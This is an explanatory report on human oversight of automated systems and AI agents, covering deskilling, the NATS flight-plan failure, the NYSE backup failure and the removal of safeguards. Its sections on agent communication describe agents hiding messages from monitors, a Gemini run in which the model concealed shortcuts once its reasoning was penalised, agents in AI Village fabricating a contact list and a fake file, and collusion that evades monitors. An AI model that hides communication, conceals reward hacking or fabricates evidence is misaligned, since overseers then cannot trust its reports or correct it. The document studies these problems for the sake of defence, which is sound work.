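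### Does overseeing AI agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. Their position paper, published in August 2026, claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

1. *Demands.* Overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the task, awareness of what the agent is doing and a readiness to question it.
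2. *Less practice.* People who hand work to agents exercise these abilities less, so the abilities weaken.
3. *Weaker checks.* Overseers then approve more actions without examining them properly.
4. *Feedback.* If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

The paper contains no experiment of its own. For the second step, it mostly cites research on people who use AI for their own work, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This does not show that an experienced supervisor gets worse at supervising. For the third step, it cites experienced programmers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The programmers may have taken these risky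 shortcuts from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential".

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused the commands less often later in a session. This result comes closer to supporting the argument, but a rest may restore someone's attention, whereas people have to relearn knowledge they have lost.

The argument depends on whether all supervision erodes skills or only passive supervision does. The 747 study suggests that pilots who stay engaged may keep their skills, which points to passive supervision as the cause. If that also holds for AI agents, the slogan is too strong, and the damage depends largely on how companies design the job. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since one of their proposals is to have people record their own decision before they see the agent's.

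They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but their reply is a prediction rather than a finding.

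Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory but did not measure anyone's skill over time. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

### Sixty flight plans an hour

On 28 August 2023, a fallback in British air traffic control worked as intended but could handle less than a tenth of the normal load. Airlines file a plan for each flight, and software at the air traffic company NATS converts the plans into data for controllers' screens. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the software's failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

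The route included two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. The software then shut itself down so that no false data would reach the controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, and the whole failure took about 20 seconds.

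Staff then had to enter flight data by hand. They could manage about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically processed 800 in a busy hour and 900 at its peak.

The software had already stored data for the next four hours of flights, but it became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. NATS therefore limited the number of flights, mainly by holding aircraft on the ground at European airports. The times below come from the inquiry and from NATS's own investigation.

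| Time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Automatic processing stops | No limit yet |
| 11:00 am | First limits begin | 360 |
| 12:30 pm | NATS tightens the limits | 60 |
| 1:00 pm | NATS tightens them again | 30 |
| 2:27 pm | Automatic processing restarts | 30 |
| 6:03 pm | The last limits end | No limit |

The final limit was below 60 because staff had to prioritize updating flights already in the air. No safety incidents resulted. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the inquiry put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

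More skill would not have made much difference. The control centre had seven terminals for manual entry, which together handled about 60 plans an hour, or about nine each. If every operator had worked twice as fast, they would have entered 120 plans, only 15 percent of the 800 in a busy hour. At the actual speed, entering all 800 would have required about 93 terminals.

NATS had provided seven terminals, enough to correct the few plans that the software normally rejects. The company says the work was mostly manual in the late 1990s and became largely automatic in 2004. Keeping the old manual office at full strength would have helped for a while, but traffic could eventually have outgrown it. For example, if an office can process 120 plans an hour by hand when airlines file 100, and traffic grows by 5 percent a year after a computer takes over, the office will no longer be able to keep up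 after four years.

| Years after automation | Plans filed per hour | Share the office could process | Backlog after a six-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | All | None |
| 4 | 122 | 99% | About 10 plans |
| 10 | 163 | 74% | About 260 plans |
| 20 | 265 | 45% | About 870 plans |

In this invented example, automation lets traffic grow beyond what the office's staff could handle manually, even though the office loses no staff, equipment or skill. Requests from robotaxis outgrew Waymo's remote staff in a similar way. Nobody notices the change from one year to the next because the office never has to handle all the traffic without automation.

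### More staff or a faster repair

NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, at a cost of £10.75 million a year, could provide 80 percent of the automatic capacity during the seven busiest months. It warned that manual entry on that scale would produce more errors and therefore an unacceptable safety risk. The inquiry's panel agreed that the expansion was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

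On cost alone, the decision is closer than it looks. If the extra staff had prevented 80 percent of the losses in 2023, they would have saved £60 million to £80 million, enough to pay for themselves if such a failure happened about once every six or seven years. The software had been in use for almost five years when it failed. But NATS has since fixed this fault, and the calculation leaves out any harm from typing errors.

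A faster repair looks like better value, because changing the rule about when to call the software's manufacturer costs very little. NATS engineers did not contact the manufacturer until 12:39 pm, four hours into the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call. At the same pace, a call by 9 am would have restored the system before the first limits took effect.

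The engineer needed for a full restart was also on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Having such engineers on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, according to NATS. The panel suggested considering this for busy periods only.

### Drills, rotation and scheduled manual running

Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, but there is little evidence about which kind of practice works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution" to deskilling.

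Drills let people rehearse rare failures safely. Casner's team recommended extra practice in simulators or on real flights, according to Inside Science. The link between recent practice and precise flying supports this, though it comes from comparing existing groups of pilots, not from an experiment that gave some of them extra practice. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, while training fast reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses.

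Most pilots in the survey that Halldale describes thought simulators were not enough without practice on ordinary flights. Pilots avoid such practice partly because they fear it will trigger alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. An airline could address this fear at little expense by agreeing beforehand how it will treat small deviations during practice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend *rotation*, which means alternating between work with and without the automatic system, for people who oversee AI agents. The Polish centres were in effect already doing this. After the AI arrived, doctors still did 47 percent of the examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the decline, working without the AI nearly half the time was not enough to prevent the decline.

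Bainbridge suggested *scheduled manual running*, in which operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift. How much worse the results are during that period depends on how much the automation normally improves them. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than they had before, so they could miss polyps when practicing without it. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so a hospital could schedule unaided work for them with almost no loss in detection.

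Processing flight plans manually at midday would disrupt traffic across the country. Doing it at three in the morning would cause little disruption, but it would show only that staff know the procedure, because a team that can enter 60 plans an hour would seem adequate on a quiet night. To test capacity, a company could replay a recorded August afternoon on a training system and count how many plans are still waiting after an hour.

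Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this loss of trust if the overseer learns about each one soon afterwards. However, they can only detect a decline in the overseer's performance, and the overseer would still need practice to reverse it.

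### Skills that are reasonable to lose

Practice takes time and money, and operators of the most reliable systems need the most practice because they get so little in normal work. Still, it is reasonable to let some skills go. Few airlines would gain much from making every pilot an expert in radio-beacon navigation again. The British flight-plan software had processed more than 15 million plans before it failed, and an independent panel agreed that a full manual replacement was not worth keeping.

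Whether staff need to be able to work manually depends on what happens while the automatic system is down, as well as on how reliable it is. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Pilots need to be able to fly without the automation because an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Holding aircraft at the gate is expensive and unpleasant for the passengers but safe, so NATS could do without the ability to enter 800 plans an hour by hand, as long as its staff could still update the data for aircraft already in the air.

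## Overseeing machine coordination that people cannot read

Even an overseer who has kept their skills needs to understand the messages that machines send one another. Most AI agents now communicate in ordinary language, so a person can follow the conversation by reading the log. Reid and colleagues call this somewhat fortuitous. Language models write this way because developers trained them on human text, and further training for speed or task success could push them towards messages that people could not understand even with complete logs.

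### Why messages drift away from ordinary language

Long messages take computing time, and the amount grows quickly in a group. Suppose five agents exchange 90 messages of 80 words each, and each agent reads the whole conversation so far before it writes. They process about 320,000 words to write 7,200. Replacing each message with an eight-word code would cut both figures by 90 percent. Software can store part of this work instead of repeating it, so the actual saving in computing time would be smaller.

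Shared conventions can also form without anyone planning them. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on timed research questions wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje (2026) analysed the wiki's records in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* and found that the agents settled on common formats within a day. Four proposed naming schemes failed within hours. The format that spread used four elements that every agent already had from its task instructions. An outsider needs those instructions to know what a label such as "G4-STATE" refers to.

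Agents could also communicate without words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, its internal state, and then picks one word or word fragment at a time. If it has 100,000 fragments to choose from, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits, though much of that may be useless to the receiver. Some single models already pass such states from one reasoning step to the next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) raises the question of whether groups of agents could share them too. People could not read these messages because they would contain no words.

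It is less clear how much agents gain from inventing their own languages. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) found no task where such languages had definitely helped. But single models already face pressure towards unreadable text. According to Reid and colleagues, the documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5 discusses a tendency to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance.

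### How agents can agree on terms by themselves

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a way for agents to build a shared vocabulary without a human translator. Suppose the delivery agents of two companies both label orders "urgent" or "fragile". With invented numbers, the procedure would run as follows:

1. *Test.* Both agents label the same 200 past orders. They disagree about "urgent" on 4 orders and about "fragile" on 30.
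2. *Certify.* The companies allow 5 percent disagreement, so "urgent" passes at 2 percent and "fragile" fails at 15.
3. *Restrict.* When the agents have to reach the same decision, they reason only with certified terms.
4. *Recheck.* They repeat the test later, in case one of them has started to use "urgent" differently.
5. *Renegotiate.* If a term no longer passes, they work out a shared meaning again.

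The method reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with language models that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training for a particular purpose. If two such models had disagreed about one order in five, they would now disagree about roughly one in ten. These figures measure agreement, not speed, although agents that understand each other presumably spend less time on corrections.

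The test does not require a term to make sense to a person, so two agents could certify the code "K7" as easily as the word "urgent". However, the test produces a list of real orders with each agent's label beside them, and a person could work out what K7 covers by studying the orders that received it. The companies would have to keep these lists, and someone would have to repeat the work after every renegotiation.

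### Three ways to keep coordination readable

Compressed signals, conventions and role-specific shorthand are efficient largely because they leave out what the receiving agent already knows. A human reader often doesn't know it, so the same omissions make the message hard to read. Reid and colleagues credit Schroeder de Witt and colleagues with framing this tension between efficiency and readability. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the same conflict and adds that unreadable protocols make it harder to diagnose errors and detect malicious behaviour.

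Reid and colleagues raise three possible responses as open questions, but do not test them. People could require every action and its reasoning to stay readable, develop tools to interpret unreadable records, or have agents produce separate records for human readers.

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue for plain language throughout. When agents interact in ordinary language, researchers can examine the text and ask an agent why it did something. But Najarro and colleagues also consider it an advantage that agents can choose between prose, code and numerical representations. People can read the group's messages only while the agents choose to write them in prose.

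Somebody therefore has to enforce the rule. A company can require plain language among its own agents and pay for the extra computing. But companies that allow shorthand may get faster results than competitors that don't, and nobody has the authority to forbid it on the open internet. Reid and colleagues describe protecting readable reasoning as a collective action problem for AI vendors and developers.

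Language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so plain language does not guarantee that people can read everything agents tell each other. One proposed defence is to reword every message before delivery. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this with agents that wrote simple computer games. Rewording cut the number of fully successful attempts from 15 of 50 to 4, or to 3 when it took the context into account. The agents evidently relied on exact wording even in plain language. Some capacity for hidden messages remained despite the rewording.

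Interpretation tools would let agents keep their efficient formats, but *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* describes attempts to translate private codes back into ordinary language as unreliable. A poor translation could be worse than none, since it may read fluently and give an overseer no reason to doubt it. Another approach is to look for signs of collusion in the models' internal activity instead of their messages. NARCBench tests such methods, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider it unclear whether the methods hold up when an adversary changes the conditions.

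Separate records are the easiest of the three to introduce. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching a readable form to each handover between agents, stating the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. The agents can use any format for the message itself, but there is a risk that the form will not match it.

Records can also lose facts as agents summarise one another's summaries. In a small experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96 percent of factual questions correctly from the text at first, but fewer than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and was told to change the style, so a current model writing a careful record would probably lose much less. Still, the result is a good reason to write every record from the original message rather than the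 previous record.

Auditors can check much of such a form against other evidence. If it reports a payment of $500, the bank's records should show it. But there is no equivalent outside record of the agent's reason for the payment, so separate records are better for checking what agents did than why they did it.

### When readable text misleads

A training error shows how written reasoning can look better while becoming less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone judging the model by what it wrote about shortcuts. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

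This kind of training reinforces any behaviour that avoids the penalty. A model can avoid it by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in the text. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The finding is about a single model's notes, not messages between agents, but the same incentive would arise if a developer rewarded agents for messages that looked safe. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping both the content of agents' messages and the scores from safety monitors out of any training reward.

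Readable messages can mislead even when no agent has a reason to hide anything. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When it asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

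An overseer who read only the chat would have seen several agents agreeing. Opening the file would have exposed the mistake in seconds, and so would an attached note identifying the file's source and the agent that created it.

### How many messages a person can check

Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it without stopping to think or check anything. At that speed, one reviewer can read at most 180 such messages an hour.

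The table applies that rate to invented workloads in which each team answers six questions an hour.

| What people check | Messages checked per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from one team | 540 | 3 |
| Everything from 100 teams | 54,000 | 300 |
| A random 1 percent from 100 teams | 540 | 3 |
| The riskiest 1 percent from 100 teams, at two minutes each | 540 | 18 |

Reading every message takes three people for every team of five agents. For most work, that would defeat the purpose of using agents. Random checks need fewer people and are good at finding faults that recur. A 1 percent sample has about a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that appears in 300 messages, but only a 1 percent chance of including a harmful message that occurs once.

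Checking the riskiest messages deals with that weakness if they are selected correctly, and at this volume a machine has to select them. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review anything irreversible, unusual or high-impact. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, beyond which the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This limit restores the forced pause that a traffic light provides, along with some of the delay.

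Readability helps with none of this arithmetic. Agents that write clearly but send ten times as many messages need ten times as many readers.

### What investigators, courts and regulators need

Investigators have more time than an overseer on duty, but they usually have to work without the people who ran the system. The wiki incident is an unusually good test of what they can recover, because the wiki kept the full text of 14,591 edits. Lütje could tie each statement to a page, a time and a user name. But the number of separate evaluation runs remained an estimate of about 876, and other ways of reconstructing the runs gave totals from roughly 800 to 1,400.

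The wiki's operator later published a log of more than five million requests to the site. The log contained 7,254 names, compared with 3,103 in the archive of edits. For 2,578 of the names in the log, there was no record of saving an edit or opening a page for editing. The archive covered everything the agents wrote but missed most of the names, because reading a page leaves no trace in its text.

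The two sources together left the most important questions unanswered. The log recorded agents' page requests but not whether they used what was on the pages. Neither source included the messages from OpenAI's testing software or the correct answers to the research questions. Lütje withdrew an earlier conclusion that newcomers had picked up the conventions by reading other agents' pages. Among the 510 groups of agents with measurable progress, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further, but it was impossible to tell from the records whether their answers were right. Lütje argues that evaluations should log what agents read and how their tasks turn out.

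Complete records can also become unreadable later. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, takes the name from the knotted cords that the Inca used for records. Many cords survive, but the people who knew how to read them do not. Similarly, a company might keep every message from a group of agents and lose the staff who knew which messages belonged to which decision. Tallam argues that a later reader should be able to establish the following without relying on anyone's memory:

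- which events made up a single action
- who requested it, and on whose authority the agents acted
- what limits applied to them
- what information they used, what they had but did not use, and what they could not reach
- which versions of the software ran
- what happened as a result

Suppose a group of agents refuses an insurance claim, and the customer sues the insurer. The text of the refusal might not show whether the agents ignored the customer's medical report or never had access to it. If they ignored it, the refusal may have been a mistake. If they never had access, the fault may lie with whoever set their permissions.

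Tallam's paper proposes the list but reports no trial of it. A company could test it with a method that Reid and colleagues suggest, which is to ask reviewers to reconstruct finished work from the records and measure their accuracy and speed. The reviewers should include people who have never worked with the system. If the agents use private codes, the company also needs to keep dated definitions, because a code's meaning may have changed since the agents sent the message.

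When agents from several companies work together, each company normally holds only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues recommend identities that every participant can verify and a shared log that reveals tampering, with each company signing the entries for its own agents. A signature prevents the company from later denying making the entry, but, as with the signed reports from connected cars, it does not prove that the entry is true.

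The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Neither article specifies the language in which agents exchange messages. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the Act does not mention risks from multiple agents.

These duties may not apply to many agents anyway. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and eight listed areas of use, including justice and education. An agent that orders office supplies would probably fall outside it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse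 and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight suits conventional AI better than agents that work largely without people.

Courts face a separate difficulty because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out, a claim over a defective product usually needs a defective part, but a group of agents can cause harm while each one works as specified. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents recognises risks from their coordination, but it is voluntary for companies.

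### The case for doing without readable messages

People already depend on machine communication that they never read. Nobody checks the signals between protective relays before a breaker opens. Readable text does not help if nobody acts on it, as with the e-mails that Knight Capital's staff overlooked. An automatic limit on the faulty router would have stopped the losses without anyone understanding the cause. On this view, companies should limit what agents can do, judge them by results and use other machines to monitor their messages.

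Hard limits are the strongest part of this argument. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that some harmful coordination may look the same as normal behaviour in any log, so they propose limits on permissions, resources and shared data that would contain the damage even if nobody detected the coordination.

One working example is CaMeL, which protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. One model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program then checks every action against rules about where data may go. In a standard test, CaMeL stopped nearly all such attacks, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it.

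Enforcing rules matters more than telling agents to follow them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite simulated markets in which telling agents not to collude had no measurable effect, while software that enforced the rules with penalties reduced collusion. But designers can limit only the harms they have thought of, and small permitted actions can together cause harm. In the connected-car study, the traffic jam grew even though every green light stayed within its limits.

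Checking results is less reliable than checking how they were produced. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. A closer look showed that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. Checking results works best when there are many varied cases with known answers. It works poorly for rare emergencies because the first bad result may be the accident that oversight was meant to prevent.

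Machine monitors can keep up with the volume. Their main weakness is that they may share the faults of the agents they watch. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Suppose a set of messages contains 10 errors and a monitor misses one error in ten. On average, one error gets through, and adding a second, independent monitor reduces that to 0.1. Now suppose that five of the errors come from a weakness that the agents and both monitors share, so neither monitor catches them, while each monitor still misses one in ten of the others. An average of 5.5 errors then get through with one monitor and 5.05 with two, so a second monitor with the same weakness helps very little.

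A company therefore has to check its monitors without relying on the agents' messages or on similar monitors. It can plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches under a normal workload. It can also send regular test alarms to check that the monitor is running, which would have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

People can also check an agent's work against known facts about the outside world. In the fruit fly laboratory, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines on the plot did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot took far less time to check than a log of the agent's work, but an error that shifted every label by one video frame could leave it looking normal.

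Planted failures test a monitor only on the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, people need to reconstruct a random sample of finished work, taking as long as necessary, and compare their conclusions with the monitor's. They can do this only if they can still read the messages in the sample or reliably translate them.

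## Deciding which safeguards to remove, and keeping removal reversible

Some signals, checkpoints and backups do more harm than good. The best evidence comes from Philadelphia, which replaced hundreds of traffic lights with stop signs and then had fewer crashes. However, an operator that removes the wrong safeguard may not find out for years, and by then may be unable to restore it.

### Traffic lights that a city was better off without

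In 1977 a state ruling disallowed traffic lights at junctions with little traffic, and Philadelphia removed 462 of them the next year, according to Streetsblog SF's *For a more walkable city replace signals with all way stops* (2018). Persaud, Hauer and colleagues (1997) measured the effect on one-way streets in *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia*.

The researchers estimated how many crashes each junction would have had with its lights still in place, combining its own record with that of similar junctions. A simple before-and-after count would have been misleading, because a junction that has had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, whatever the city does. Suppose similar junctions average three crashes a year and one junction had five. The estimate for that junction might then be four. If it has three crashes after the change, the researchers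 would count one crash as prevented by the stop signs, not two.

| Type of crash | Reduction with stop signs |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 24% |
| Angle and turning crashes | 24% |
| Rear-end crashes | 29% |
| Vehicle hitting a pedestrian | 18% |

Pedestrian crashes at night fell by 46 percent, according to Streetsblog Denver's *To Make Streets Safer, Seattle May Get Rid of Traffic Signals* (2017). The figures for individual crash types are less certain than the total. CMF Clearinghouse's *Remove unwarranted signal (one-lane, one-way streets, excluding major arterials)* reports a standard error of 14 percentage points for its estimate of the effect on angle and turning crashes, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 51 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase.

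The likely explanation is speed. A driver with a green light has no reason to slow down, and some accelerate to beat the yellow, whereas an all-way stop sign slows everyone who obeys it.

All these junctions were on one-lane, one-way streets with too little traffic to justify a light, and none were on major roads. The result therefore supports removing lights that a city did not need, but not handing junctions over to machines, because a stop sign is itself a human-readable safeguard. It is simpler than a traffic light and keeps working in a power cut.

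Cities may have many traffic lights they could remove. *On the Benefits of Traffic Signal Removal* (Rojc, 2015) reports that researchers at Wayne State University sampled 100 of Detroit's lights and concluded that the city could remove 460, or 30 percent of its total. Detroit has lost much of its population, so other cities probably have a smaller surplus.

*Shared space* streets go further and omit most signs and markings, so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to watch one another. A review titled *Shared Space* found that crash rates at early schemes in the Netherlands and Britain were no higher than on comparable streets, and in some cases may have been lower. But many of the evaluations covered short periods and had no comparison street. A first year without crashes is weak evidence that a street is safer, because a street that averages two crashes a year has about a 14 percent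 chance of having none in any particular year.

Crash counts also leave out people who can no longer use the street. The review warns that people with poor sight may have to avoid shared-space streets, and if the crash rate improves, their absence may be part of the reason. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, nobody has yet determined scientifically whether shared space is safer than a conventional design.

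### A backup that stopped the opening auctions

A safeguard can also itself cause a failure. On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for most of its stocks because its backup system was running when it should have been off. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026).

The evening before, staff had switched on the backup for planned maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. At about 11 pm an automatic check of the backup failed, both because the hardware work was unfinished and because the backup was still on. Staff knew only about the hardware work and manually marked the check as passed.

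After midnight the main system started as usual. The main system and the backup then both tried to connect to the service that combines prices from all US exchanges, and the backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on the NYSE. The backup sent leftover quotes with a price of zero. A security's first quote of the day normally follows its opening auction, so after these quotes another NYSE program recorded that the auctions had already taken place.

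Staff soon noticed that both systems were running. At 1:48 am they shut down the backup and restarted the main system, which erased the false records. The main system then reloaded them from the other program, and nobody noticed.

At 9:30 am the main system skipped 2,824 auctions and went straight to continuous trading. Some first trades were at prices far from those on other exchanges, and the price bands formed around those trades. Suppose a stock is trading elsewhere at $25 and its first NYSE trade is at $20. A 5 percent band then forbids any trade above $21, so the price cannot return to $25 without a pause. Trading in 84 securities paused almost at once.

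At 9:48 the exchange announced "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many securities were affected. The exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades. The NYSE paid over $5.77 million to members who claimed losses, and in March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

In a statement published by Markets Media (2023), the exchange blamed a manual error in the backup's configuration. That is accurate but incomplete, because the exchange also had no procedure for checking that its auctions had taken place. Staff monitored only whether each security was open for trading.

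The trading pauses proved useful even though wrong prices had triggered them. Each pause ends with an auction, so market makers were able to hold the auctions that the 84 securities had missed.

Halts can misfire too. In March 2015 the NYSE's sister exchange Arca wrongly stopped trading in 134 securities on every exchange for about 20 minutes, according to the SEC. The damage a safeguard does should count against it, along with upkeep and delay. Neither case shows that exchanges should do without backups or halts, though, because an order about one morning's failure does not cover the failures that a backup prevented.

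### A rule for deciding

Weighing a safeguard's cost against the losses it prevents leaves out the value of being able to restore it later. With that value included, an operator should remove a safeguard if

*S* > *pD* + *R*

where *S* is the yearly saving, including any damage the safeguard itself would have caused, *p* is the chance in any year of a failure that the safeguard would have contained, and *D* is the extra loss from that failure without it. *R* is the yearly value of being able to restore the safeguard, which the operator gives up by removing it for good.

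Suppose a port with automated cranes still has a manual control room. Using invented numbers, say that closing the room would save $500,000 a year, but if the automation then failed, losses would be $20 million higher than with the room open. The port values the ability to reopen the room at $100,000 a year.

| Chance of failure in a year | Expected extra loss | Loss plus value of restoring | Yearly saving | Better choice |
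|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $500,000 | Remove |
| 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | Remove |
| 1 in 10 | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 | $500,000 | Keep |

The port should keep the room if the chance is above 2 percent. A best guess of 1 percent therefore favours removal, but the truth could be ten times higher or lower. If all three values in the table are equally likely, the average chance is 3.7 percent and the expected loss is $740,000, so the port should keep the room. The high value dominates the average because being wrong in that direction costs far more.

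Experience resolves this uncertainty slowly. Ten years without a failure would make the 10 percent estimate less plausible, but the average would fall only to about 2 percent, almost exactly the break-even point. The break-even point for reservation junctions was similarly sensitive to how often cars break down inside a junction, which nobody knows.

*R* is the hardest number to estimate, but an operator can often avoid losing it. If the port can store the control room's equipment in working order and keep a few people trained for $60,000 a year, its saving falls to $440,000, but it can still reopen the room. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the port is $240,000 a year ahead, compared with $200,000 if it scraps everything.

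The rule also gives the wrong answer if *D* covers only the operator's losses. Waymo bore little of the harm when a stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes in San Francisco. A regulator has to include everyone else's losses in *D*.

### Why a removed safeguard is hard to bring back

Scrapped equipment is the most obvious obstacle to restoring a safeguard. The manufacturer may have stopped making it, and users may have discarded their own equipment for using it. A radio beacon, for example, is useless to an aircraft that no longer carries the receiver. The staff trained to operate the safeguard may also have left or retired.

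Removing a safeguard can also become harder to reverse when traffic outgrows it, as flight plans outgrew manual entry in Britain. Suppose a junction can handle 1,000 cars an hour with lights and 1,500 without them. When the city removes the lights, 900 cars arrive each hour, so the city could restore them without causing a jam. The quicker route then attracts more drivers, until 1,400 cars arrive each hour. If the city restores the lights now, the queue grows by 400 cars an hour and reaches 800 by the end of a two-hour rush.

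Authorities also rewrite rules when they remove a safeguard. By law, conventional US air routes run between radio beacons, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to cancel, amend or replace routes whenever it switches a beacon off. One FAA proposal in 2026 covered changes to 14 routes. Returning a beacon to ordinary use would mean changing routes and charts again.

### Radio beacons as a reduced backup

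The FAA's beacon programme set out to remove some of its navigation beacons and keep the rest as a fallback. The beacons, called VORs, show a pilot the aircraft's direction from a known point on the ground. Satellite navigation (GPS) has largely replaced them, and over 95 percent were past their economic life when the removals began. Flying magazine reported that replacing them all would cost $1 billion.

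But GPS signals are weak and easy to disrupt. Attackers can jam them, or *spoof* them by sending false ones. Natural events can also affect every user at once. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in January 2026 disturbances in the upper atmosphere interrupted the FAA's satellite-based guidance for precise landings, at one point across its entire service area. Less precise approaches still worked.

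The FAA first proposed removing about 500 beacons. After pilots and other users objected, it cut that to 308 and increased the number of airports where an aircraft could land without GPS from 145 to 189, according to AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*. AOPA represents aircraft owners and pilots and had lobbied for the change.

The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) describes how a pilot who loses GPS can either fly from beacon to beacon or go to a designated airport within 100 nautical miles and land without GPS or radar. The FAA kept most beacons in the western mountains and others that serve ocean routes. Elsewhere, it extended each beacon's approved range at 5,000 feet from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area one beacon covers and requires no new equipment on aircraft. Most airliners have a separate fallback that measures distances to ground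 stations, and the FAA is adding more than 120 of these stations.

The programme ran out of money before it was complete. Lawrence told a meeting in April 2026 that removals would end in July, with 215 of the planned 303 beacons gone. The FAA decided to keep some extra beacons to improve coverage, but test flights had shown that some signals did not reach as far as planned, so gaps remain. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) calls the pattern too complex for every pilot to work out and proposes shading the gaps on charts.

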